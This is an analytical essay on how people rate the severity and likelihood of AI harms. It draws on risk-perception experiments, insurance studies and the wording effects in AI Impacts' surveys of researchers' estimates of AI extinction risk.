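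Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such formula could capture how seriously people take an accident. They asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents that varied in how many people died and how much they revealed about future danger. A bus skidding on ice reveals little, since everyone knows that buses sometimes skid, but a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car reveals a danger to everyone who drives that model.

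The number of deaths strongly affected how much suffering and grief the women thought each accident caused. But it was unrelated to their other ratings of seriousness: how worried they would be, how many people should hear about the accident, and how much effort should go into preventing another. Those ratings depended more on what the accident revealed.

In a second study, 78 students imagined an accident with one or two deaths for each of 30 hazards. They rated how far each accident would be a warning of more trouble, and how serious it would be overall. The average ratings for the two questions were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94. This figure probably overstates how closely one person's two judgements would match, because the same students answered both questions and the analysis used averages.

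It can be reasonable to ignore the death toll when judging how serious a harm is. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, but it changed the whole industry because people took it as a sign that nobody had the technology under control. Similarly, it would be reasonable to investigate the first fraud by live video imitation more thoroughly than the hundredth, even if the hundredth cost more. But if a survey asks only how "serious" a harm is, some respondents will answer about the suffering it causes and others about what it reveals about the technology, and a researcher who sees only the numbers can't tell which.

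### What "serious" can mean for an AI harm

Suppose criminals clone a young man's voice from videos he posted online. They call his grandmother, say in his voice that he is in jail abroad, and persuade her to send her life savings of $60,000. She never gets the money back. Now suppose another group uses the same method on a million households but asks each for only $300 so that the banks won't notice. One household in a hundred pays, for a total of $3 million, and the banks later refund most of it. Many people who hear about the calls stop trusting familiar voices on the phone.

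These invented cases differ in at least five ways that affect their severity. Intensity is how badly the harm hurts one victim, and scale is how many people it affects. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the damage. Unequal burden is how much of the harm falls on people less able to protect themselves. The fifth is damage to things people share, such as trust in recorded or spoken evidence, which can hurt people the criminals never called.

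In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose a safety classification for research on deceptive AI that uses similar dimensions. They separately score the possible harm's magnitude, reversibility, scale and effect on vulnerable people, as well as how many ethical principles misuse could violate. The worst score on any dimension determines the level of safeguards, so low scores on the others can't offset one grave danger.

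Two careful raters might agree on the following scores for the phone frauds, where 5 is the worst:

| Dimension | One family | A million households |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity for the worst-hit victim | 5 | 2 |
| Number of people affected | 1 | 5 |
| Difficulty of reversing the harm | 5 | 2 |
| Unequal burden | 4 | 3 |
| Damage to shared trust | 1 | 4 |

The first rater cares most about ruined lives, so she gives intensity 40% of the weight, reversibility 30% and the other three dimensions 10% each. Her weights give the family's case a score of 4.1 and the mass fraud 2.6. The second rater cares most about society as a whole, so he gives the number of people 40%, shared trust 30% and the other three dimensions 10% each. His weights give the family's case 2.1 and the mass fraud 3.9. If both raters used only each case's worst score, as Starace and colleagues do for research, the two cases would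 tie at 5.

The two raters disagree about what counts, and neither has made a factual mistake, so better data on fraud wouldn't bring them to agree. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar index for energy technologies, where the ranking depended on what the index included and how much weight each part got. They concluded that scientists shouldn't be the only ones to choose a measure of risk, because they have no special insight into what society should value. Even a simple count involves such a choice. As Slovic explains in Science News' *Risky Business*, measuring a risk by lost years of life gives more weight to the young, while counting deaths treats quick and lingering deaths as equal.

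The raters could also disagree about facts. One might expect the banks to refund the $300 payments, and the other might not. They might disagree about whether people would stop trusting voices on the phone, or for how long. Evidence could in principle settle these questions, and would change the scores in the table without changing anyone's weights.

Many real disputes involve disagreements about both facts and values. When lay respondents in 1979 expected 100,000 deaths from a nuclear disaster and engineers expected at most 3,300, they disagreed about a fact. People who agreed on every engineering estimate could still disagree about values, such as whether 3,300 deaths in one accident are worse than 3,300 deaths spread over many years. To separate the two kinds of disagreement, researchers need to ask for scores and weights separately, because a single severity score combines them. The separate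 answers can show whether the raters need more evidence or need to argue about what matters.

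## How disbelief in a scenario lowers its judged severity

A risk manager at the clerk's company rates the likelihood and severity of each scenario on a scale from 1 to 5. She doesn't believe a scenario in which a fabricated call causes the whole company to fail, so she enters 1 for likelihood, which fairly reflects her opinion. She also enters 1 for severity. That is a mistake, because the severity rating should reflect how bad the company's failure would be if it happened, and she knows it would be terrible.

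People who dismiss a scenario judge it implausible and conclude that nobody needs to assess its severity. Some leave the severity box blank, and others put in a low number because they have to enter something. The low number does more damage because later readers can mistake it for a considered answer, whereas they can see from a blank that nobody has thought about the question.

### Answering a different question

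The manager may have answered the severity question as if it were another question about likelihood. In everyday English, someone who says that a fraud "isn't a serious threat" may mean that it would do little damage or that it won't happen, and may not have decided which. People can read a survey question about the severity "of this scenario" either way unless they are told to suppose that the scenario has happened.

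Even asking people to suppose that a scenario is true may not make them accept it. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, tested whether people accept what a story tells them. In their second experiment, 401 people recruited through online crowdsourcing each read one of two dilemmas. In one, the reader is driving a truck towards a car with five people inside and can swerve into a bystander instead. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the reader pushes an innocent person off a cliff. The text stated as fact who would die and who would live under each choice. The researchers also asked participants how probable each outcome was.

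On average, participants gave the stated deaths a probability of about 77% and the stated survivals about 54%, whereas anyone who fully believed the text would have answered 100% every time. They especially doubted the gangster. When the text said that someone would live, they put the chance at roughly 40% in the hostage story and 68% in the truck story.

People who doubted that killing one person would save the other five were less likely to call it the better option. These doubts don't seem to have been excuses made up afterwards, because people who gave their probabilities before choosing gave similar figures to those who gave them after. People who were also offered an option in which nobody died gave similar figures too, even though most of them chose it and so had nothing to excuse. But the researchers measured the doubts without varying them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether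 the doubts caused the choices.

If readers of AI scenarios behave in the same way, some of those told to suppose that the company has collapsed will still half expect someone to stop the payment. Their severity scores will then reflect a mix of the collapse and the near miss they find easier to believe. Specialists may also differ in what they assume. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, surveyed eight researchers and found that those who rated scenarios low focused on the obstacles, while those who rated them high seemed to assume that the obstacles had been overcome. Two people with the same beliefs can give very different scores if one considers whether something will happen and the other considers what follows if it does.

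### Treating a small chance as no chance

People can also accept that a harm has a 1% chance and then act as if it had none. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, observed this in an experiment with real money. Participants bid for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. At 1%, the average loss is 4 cents, so someone who cares only about averages would bid about 4 cents. The mean bids were close to the average loss at every probability except 1%, where some participants bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

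When McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40 in a second experiment, the participants split again, so the first split probably didn't happen just because 4 cents is too little to bother about. They were still split after 50 rounds. People learn slowly from experience here because, in 50 independent rounds with a 1% chance of loss in each, there is about a 60% chance that the loss never happens, and a person who never insures will then feel he was right.

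*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports much the same result from a similar experiment with large sums and very small probabilities. According to the abstract, many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

In *Prospect Theory*, the best-known theory of such choices, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people weigh outcomes using "decision weights" instead of probabilities. These weights are generally lower than the probabilities but higher when the probabilities are small. This overweighting of small probabilities may help to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. It fits the participants who bid far too much, but it can't explain why others bid nothing.

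*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* reports a series of 1977 laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. It offers two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold, or each further dollar lost may hurt them less than the one before, so that a loss a hundred times larger feels less than a hundred times as bad. Only the first explanation involves treating a small chance as zero. The second is about severity, so a person or company that doesn't insure against a rare disaster may still believe it could happen.

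AI harms differ from these gambles because nobody can state their probabilities exactly. It isn't clear whether this vagueness makes people give a risk more or less weight. In the large-stakes experiment, fewer people refused to pay when the probabilities were vague than when they were exact, and the rest offered more. But in *Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman took earlier work by Ellsberg and Fellner to imply that people give vague probabilities less weight.

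Someone who has rounded a scenario's likelihood down to zero has no practical reason to think about its severity, because the expected harm is zero however severe the scenario would be. If some members of a panel do this and others are alarmed, the panel's average severity rating will mislead. For example, if half of them rate the severity 1 and half rate it 5, the average is 3, which suggests moderate concern even though no member gave that rating.

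### Refusing to accept the story's terms

Some readers of an unrealistic story won't accept its terms, so they don't calculate anything. Moral psychologists have to consider this because they often use far-fetched dilemmas. In the most famous one, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Many participants must wonder whether one man's body would really stop a trolley, and why nobody can shout a warning.

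*When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019) reports two experiments, with a total of 417 participants, on whether such doubts matter. The researchers wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each dilemma, with the same available actions and stated consequences. The implausible versions led to more deontological judgements, meaning people more often stuck to a rule such as "do not kill" even though the story said breaking it would save more lives.

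The researchers had two possible reasons for expecting this result. People may weigh costs and benefits using their own odds, so that a sacrifice that probably won't work no longer looks worthwhile. Or they may resist being pushed towards a conclusion, which psychologists call reactance. The difference would matter to anyone writing about AI harms, because explaining how a harm would come about might persuade a reader who doubts the odds, but a reader who feels that the author has rigged the story might see the extra detail as further manipulation.

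These experiments measured moral judgements, and people may rate severity differently. There is also some evidence that plausibility affects what people would do more than what they think is right. Carron, Brigaud and colleagues, in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024), gave 334 French psychology students three dilemmas, either with the usual background story or as bare questions. Students who read the story were more willing to say they would sacrifice one person to save five, partly because the story made the sacrifice seem more plausible. But they found the sacrifice no more acceptable than the other students did. Carron and others found a similar pattern in 2022 with dilemmas about COVID-19.

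If people respond to AI scenarios in the same way, those who disbelieve a scenario may be less willing to spend money on preventing the harm but still agree that it would be terrible. That would be sensible, because the likelihood of a harm should affect how much people spend on preventing it but not how severe they judge it to be. This is a hopeful guess, though, because moral judgements did change in the 2019 experiments, and neither study measured how bad people thought an outcome would be.

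### What double counting does to a ranking

Lowering a severity score out of disbelief can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example of harms A and B, suppose the manager finds B so unlikely that she records its cost as $100 million instead of $1 billion. When a colleague then multiplies likelihood by cost, B's low likelihood is counted twice, which can move B below A.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity as recorded | Expected harm |
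|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $10 million | $4 million |
| B, recorded correctly | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million |
| B, marked down for being unlikely | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |

B has gone from five times as large as A to half as large. The manager could have changed the ranking with a smaller adjustment, because any figure for B below $200 million puts it behind A.

She would also have got $2 million by leaving the severity at $1 billion and cutting the likelihood to 0.2%. If she thinks the chance is 0.2%, she should say so, and then her colleagues can ask why. Instead, the form gives the likelihood as 2%, and the rest of her doubt is in the severity column, where nobody will look for it.

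The mistake is worst for the least likely harms. If the manager multiplies every severity by its likelihood before writing it down, and her colleague then multiplies by the likelihood again, A's expected harm falls 60%, from $4 million to $1.6 million, and B's falls 98%, from $20 million to $400,000. In a long list, this would push rare disasters towards the bottom even though nobody decided that they matter less.

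Lowering a severity figure because of doubt also makes the list harder to update. Suppose an engineer reports next year that live imitations no longer flicker, and the manager now thinks that B has a 5% chance. If she had recorded the full $1 billion, she could multiply it by 5% and get $50 million. With $100 million on the form, she gets $5 million, and she can't see from the form that the old figure reflects a doubt she no longer has.

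### The case for dismissing a scenario

Dismissing a scenario is still often reasonable, most obviously because nobody has time to examine everything. If a proper assessment takes two days and the company has 200 scenarios, one analyst would need 400 working days to assess them all. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, use this idea to explain why people often don't insure against rare, large losses even at good prices. In their model, people try to do the best they can on average, but may reasonably ignore a rare event if finding out its true probability takes too much effort.

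This is a good reason to give a scenario low priority, but not to think its harm would be mild, since an analyst who skips a scenario learns nothing about it. The argument also works better for likelihood than for severity, because a rough judgement of severity often takes little effort. The manager could say within a minute that the collapse of the company would be a disaster, but she might not know how likely it is even after months of research. A quick look at severity could therefore help her decide which likelihoods to research.

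Another reason to dismiss scenarios is that extreme claims are easy to make. The author of a scenario can turn a $1 billion loss into a $1 trillion loss just by changing the number. If readers paid attention in proportion to the claimed damage, they would reward whoever exaggerated most. A reader can guard against this by asking for better evidence as the claim gets larger. The $1 trillion version would have the same expected harm as B if its likelihood were 0.002%, and she may well think it is lower.

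A reader who doubts, for lack of evidence, that the event will happen should lower her estimate of its likelihood. If she accepts that it could happen but doubts that it would cost anything like $1 trillion, she should lower her estimate of its severity, because the author's figure is a guess and she has reason to think it is a bad one.

This distinction matters most when a single step in the story accounts for most of the damage. Suppose there is a 2% chance that criminals use a fabricated call to steal $10 million from the company. In the author's version, the theft frightens the company's lenders, who withdraw their money, and the company collapses at a total cost of $500 million. The manager finds the theft believable but gives the collapse only a 5% chance of following from it. For her, the average cost of a theft is

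(0.95 × $10 million) + (0.05 × $500 million) = $34.5 million

If the scenario on the form is "a theft by fabricated call", she is right to enter $34.5 million instead of $500 million, and she has lowered the severity because she finds part of the story implausible. If the scenario is "a theft that destroys the company", she should keep the $500 million and enter a likelihood of 0.1%, which is 5% of 2%. Thefts that don't destroy the company then need their own row, with a likelihood of 1.9% and a cost of $10 million. The total expected harm is $690,000 either way.

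She goes wrong only if she counts her doubt twice by multiplying the 0.1% likelihood by the $34.5 million severity, which gives $34,500, one-twentieth of the right answer. The form therefore has to state exactly which event is being scored before anyone can say whether disbelief should lower the severity score.

The most troubling reason to dismiss a scenario is that a tiny probability of a vast harm can dominate the ranking. Suppose a harm would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. If its probability is one in a million, its expected harm is $100 million, five times that of B. If its probability is one in a billion, its expected harm is $100,000, one-fortieth that of A. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other, yet the choice decides whether this harm ranks first or last. A manager who ranked scenarios strictly by expected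 harm might spend her entire budget on the remote scenario whose author made the highest estimates.

She could reasonably refuse, because she objects to letting a number that nobody can estimate control her decisions. But the harm would still cost $100 trillion if it happened. She could record that figure, note that the harm's likelihood is too uncertain to rank, and keep it separate from the ordinary list.

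Some people would instead ignore every harm below a chosen probability, but the result then depends on how finely they divide up the harm. If eight independent fraud scenarios each have a 3% chance of happening, a 5% threshold would exclude all of them, even though there is a 22% chance that at least one happens. Anyone using a threshold should therefore apply it to the harm as a whole, not to each scenario.

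### When severity changes the judged likelihood

The severity of an outcome can also affect how likely people think it is. In *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), participants saw a clear and objective representation of an event's probability, but they still judged a controllable event more likely when its outcome was extremely bad than when it was fairly neutral.

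This apparent error makes more sense under the researchers' explanation, which is that guessing too low often does more harm than guessing too high. A bank employee who wrongly suspects a good payment wastes a phone call, while one who trusts a fraudulent payment may lose a customer's savings. If someone asks her how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, she has reason to err on the high side, especially when she can still stop it. On this account, people adjust their answers to avoid the more harmful mistake, but the badness of the outcome doesn't distort their underlying estimates.

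In surveys, likelihood and severity scores tend to rise together if people rate severe harms as more likely, but also if they give low severity scores to scenarios they don't believe. So researchers can't tell from a positive correlation alone which judgement influenced the other, or whether the severe harms on the list really were more likely.

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when a possible outcome arouses intense feelings, people focus on how bad it is and not on whether it will happen. For example, people may stop flying after a plane crash that they suspect was terrorism, although some of them admit that the risk is exceedingly small. Sunstein also describes a cautious person who might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. Something would be seriously wrong if he paid the same $100 when the chance was 1 in 100,000, because his average loss would be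 less than 1 cent instead of 90 cents.

Sunstein points out that probability neglect may also lead people to treat some risks as if they didn't exist, even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial. This resembles the split in the insurance experiments, where some people bid nothing and others bid far too much. Both groups seem to have given little thought to what a 1% chance was worth.

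Sunstein thinks that large differences in likelihood often affect behaviour, though less than standard theory predicts, and that people pay more attention to likelihood when they can see what they lose by neglecting it. He also says that people might do well to concentrate on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability to an outcome. This exception covers many AI harms. Worrying about a catastrophe of unknown probability isn't necessarily the same mistake as ignoring good statistics on air travel.

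### Raters who changed one score and not the other

Ordinary people can change their judgment of a harm's severity while barely changing their judgment of its plausibility. In Barnett and colleagues' study of media harms, GPT-4 also rewrote each of its stories as if a transparency law, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, were in force. Article 50 includes rules on telling people when content comes from AI. After the researchers discarded stories that didn't depict the intended harm, 117 pairs remained. Each of the 234 raters, all living in the United States, read three pairs and scored both versions on scales from 1 to 5. For each pair, half of the ratings came from people who read the original first and half from people who read the rewrite first.

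The original stories had an average severity of 3.66 and an average plausibility of 3.94. When the stories were rewritten with the law in force, severity fell by 0.38 points and plausibility by only 0.03. In one original story, a reader named Mary can't get out of a partisan echo chamber of AI-written news. In the rewritten version, labels on the AI articles prompt her to question them and look for human writers who disagree. Raters gave the original a severity of 4.67 and the rewritten version 2 points less.

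The pattern varied by subject. For stories about copyright, severity fell by 0.89 points while plausibility rose by 0.11. For stories about journalists' jobs and other effects on labour, severity fell by 0.63 and plausibility by 0.26. None of the changes in plausibility for individual subjects was statistically significant. If the raters had been using both scales to give a single overall judgment, the two scores should have moved together much more closely.

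But the result doesn't rule out dismissal, where people rate a harm as less severe because they find the story harder to believe. The law made the harms in the stories milder, and raters gave them lower severity scores. The researchers didn't try to make any story less believable, and raters found most of the stories plausible, with an average score close to 4 out of 5.

Individual changes in plausibility had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, so many raters found one version more plausible than the other, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out in the average. Some raters who found the new version less plausible may also have rated it less severe for that reason, but the average plausibility and severity ratings can't show whether they did. Raters were also told that the second story was a rewritten version of the first, which may have prompted them to look for what had changed.

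A direct test would have two groups read about the same AI harm, with the same victims and losses, but one version would include a step that most people find hard to believe. Both groups would then rate the severity on the assumption that the harm had happened. Researchers could easily adapt the design of the 2019 experiments on moral dilemmas, which was similar. If the group that read the less believable version gave lower severity scores, disbelief would be the likely reason, because the harm would be the same in both versions.

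## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Many surveys about AI ask how concerned people are about a harm rather than how severe it would be. Concern combines likelihood and severity, and each respondent decides how to weigh the two. Researchers therefore can't use these answers to find out whether people rate a harm as less severe because they doubt it will happen.

The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial"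 or "extreme" concern. The shares were 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses.

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their results can't show which. I suspect deepfakes scored high mostly because they are likely and engineered viruses mostly because they would be deadly, but the same percentages are also consistent with the reverse.

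AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers people who had published at top AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, 83% now considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. The share was 77% for the manipulation of public opinion and only 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. The small fall from 86% to 83% for false information is ambiguous in the same way as the original figure, since researchers may have come to think deepfakes slightly less likely or slightly less harmful.

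### What each kind of question can show

Suppose one researcher thinks that fabricated videos have a 90% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and another thinks they have a 9% chance of causing $10 billion. Both expect $900 million of harm on average, and both might tick "substantial concern" in a survey. But the first should prepare to live with the damage, while the second may do better to try to prevent it.

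*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study, asked experts to rate probability, severity and overall concern separately, which can reveal differences between them. Ratings in words are hard to compare, though, because people use the words differently. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The article adds these up to say that more than half believe AI could wipe out humanity. That is a fair use of "could", but one respondent may mean a 1% chance by "moderate risk" and another a 30% chance.

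The word "risk" can also make a question harder to interpret. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A respondent who considers a 2% chance of catastrophe a major risk could give that answer and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

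A ranking avoids the problem of vague words, but it gives only an order. Someone who thinks every AI harm is trivial and someone who thinks they are all terrible can both rank deepfakes first. Asking for a single main concern gives even less information. Portfolio mentions a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their primary concern. The article notes that this is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think an extreme outcome has a real chance of happening and still worry more about other things from day to day.

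A probability for a defined event is the only one of these answers that anyone can later score against what happened. The event's definition includes a minimum severity, such as an accident that kills more than a million people, so the only question of severity left is how far the damage would exceed that threshold. But small changes to the event or the answer box can greatly change the probability respondents give.

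### Four versions of a question about extinction

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others got a version that named the cause, human inability to control advanced AI, or one that added a 100-year deadline. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the three groups should come from the wording or from chance.

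Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question. They had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, caused by inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
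| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" effects, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The version about losing control of AI had the higher figures, though it should have had the lower ones, because loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. The same thing had happened in the 2022 survey. Grace (2022) called it weird and suggested that it might be an accident of who got which question, which was reasonable when each group had about 150 people. But the medians were the same again in 2023 with much larger groups, and the gap of 3.2 points between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys. A better explanation may be that, as in the conjunction fallacy, naming a cause gives people a story that makes the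 outcome easier to believe.

The fourth question, by contrast, drew surprisingly low estimates, with a mean of only 9%. It assumed that such capable machines exist, which ought to raise the chance of disaster, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. Perhaps people assigned a lower probability to disaster because they also had to assign some to the good outcomes. The survey can't confirm this, since the question differed from the others in several ways.

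Wording can affect answers about dates even more, which matters for any harm that depends on machines more capable than today's. The researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of them gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied an even chance within 34 years. The other half gave years for fixed probabilities, which shortened the estimate to 17 years.

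AI Impacts combined the two sets of answers to get an even chance that AI could do every task by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. Portfolio reports that the dates in the December 2024 answers were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science, and that people answering about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

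These dates also depend on how the analysts process the answers. Each researcher gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so the analysts have to fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls.

### What a single average hides

The general extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and newspapers can quote either as what AI researchers think. It is easy to see how one set of answers can produce both. Suppose ten people answer

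0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is 16.3%, although nobody in the group believes the chance is 16%. It is that high because the two most worried people contribute 120 of the 163 points. If the most worried person had said 100% instead of 70%, the mean would have risen to 19.3% and the median would not have changed.

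Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. So although researchers may be reported as putting the risk at 5%, about one in twenty of them said 70% or more, and at least as many said zero.

The median better describes a typical respondent, and a few careless answers hardly affect it. The mean is more useful to someone who wants to act on the survey but doesn't know which respondents to trust, because it is the probability they would get by treating each respondent as equally likely to be right. The mean here is more than three times the median, so the choice between them matters in any calculation of expected harm.

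Kauk also put the question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median was 10%, which is also the median that Portfolio reports for the researchers in December 2024. But the middle 90% of the models' answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas 26% of the researchers gave at least 25% when AI Impacts pooled the three extinction wordings. Anyone who saw only the medians would think the two groups agreed. (Kauk suspects that the models are partly repeating published surveys, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence about the risk.)

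The researchers' median answer doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but opinion moved less than this suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other once half the group answers 10% or more. In 2023, between 41% and 51% did so, depending on the wording, and in 2024, 51% did across the pooled wordings. A move from 5% to 10% by about one respondent in ten would be enough to double the median.

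### Why very small probabilities are hard to elicit

If a survey accepts only whole percentages, someone who thinks a harm has a 1 in 10,000 chance has to choose between 0%, which means it can't happen, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Allowing decimals helps only if she can tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.0001% chance, and hardly anyone gets to practise that. Suppose she gives each of a hundred different events a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a colleague gives each a one in a million chance. Both should expect none of the events to happen, so the outcomes would probably not show which of them was right.

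Mistakes in estimating very small probabilities don't cancel out, because nobody can answer less than 0%. If nine people enter 0.001% and a tenth person misreads the question and enters 50%, the mean is about 5%. The median is still 0.001%, but it would also be wrong if most of the group made the same mistake.

Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of the public (Karger and colleagues, 2023). College graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people had seen example odds for other low-probability events.

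Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 1 in 50 and 1 in 50 million. In the earlier example, a factor of only a thousand moved the $100 trillion harm from first place to last.

The lower answers were not necessarily the accurate ones. Examples of very rare events can teach people how to use an unfamiliar scale, but they can also suggest that the researcher expects a very small number. A fairer test might give some people rare examples and others a mixture of rare and common ones. If the answers still differed by a factor of thousands, I would doubt that most respondents had a probability in mind before anyone asked.

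AI researchers may also have trouble expressing very small probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its survey methods, lists the objection that people may write 5% when 0.01% or even 0.000001% would represent their view better. Grace and colleagues think that researchers' quantitative training may reduce this effect. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so showing researchers more examples of risks probably wouldn't make their answers fall sharply.

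Researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of extinction. AI Impacts uses this result to argue that the headline figure didn't come from worried researchers being more likely to take the survey. This is a good argument, but we would also expect the same result if 5% were simply the number people write when something seems unlikely but not impossible. The survey is strong evidence that many AI researchers won't dismiss the possibility of extinction, but much weaker evidence that the typical researcher would accept a bet at 19 to 1.

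### What to check before comparing two figures

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, but the cited statement gives no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

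These three figures don't show who is most worried. Williams's is the highest, but it assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of one happening, and that it would cut the danger to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%, which is lower than Irving's. Irving's estimate may cover centuries, so Irving's figure for the next ten years could be lower than Hubinger's.

Two figures are comparable only if they concern the same event, by the same date, under the same conditions. "Extinction" and "extinction or disempowerment" are different events, and headlines often drop "or disempowerment." Comparing surveys also requires knowing the answer format, who answered, and which average the report gives. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at a Harvard talk nearly the same question AI Impacts used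 and got a median ten times higher.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Harvard audience, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction or disempowerment | Extinction or disempowerment |
| Date | None | None |
| Condition | None | AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" |
| Format | Any number | Seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%" |
| Sample | 1,321 published researchers | 89 people at a talk on AI extinction |
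| Average | Median, 5% | Middle of the median range, 50% |

The answer format alone would make these figures hard to compare. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at 4% would both tick "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares count as 2.5% when they calculate a mean. The sample matters at least as much, because people who attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to be typical of the public. Kestin and Soares mention both differences, as well as the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

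The researchers' sample also has problems. Only 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and about 10% did in the following survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear an AI catastrophe.

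AI Impacts replies that its invitation doesn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who start answering finish the survey. But about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave before they start answering, as Dietterich did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias in the other direction, since such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

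Comparisons are more reliable when one study asks the same people the same question twice. The Harvard audience answered before and after hearing Soares, who runs an institute devoted to AI risk, and their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The question's event, condition and format were the same both times, as was the sample, so the talk and discussion probably caused the rise, either by persuading people or by making them reluctant to disagree with the speaker.

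## Where experts and the public differ, and why

Experts and the public differ in age, job and much else, which complicates comparing their views, but researchers can at least ask both groups the same questions. Three recent projects did this. In two, the public was more worried about AI than the experts were. In the third and newest, the experts thought a serious AI harm was nearly twice as likely as the public did.

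### Rating 71 things AI might do

Brauner and colleagues, who applied the psychometric model to AI, compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 German adults. A preprint from August 2025 gives the detailed figures, and the peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. The experts had to report at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, authors' published email addresses and forwarded invitations. Of the 119, nine called themselves a recognised authority and 11 claimed only basic knowledge.

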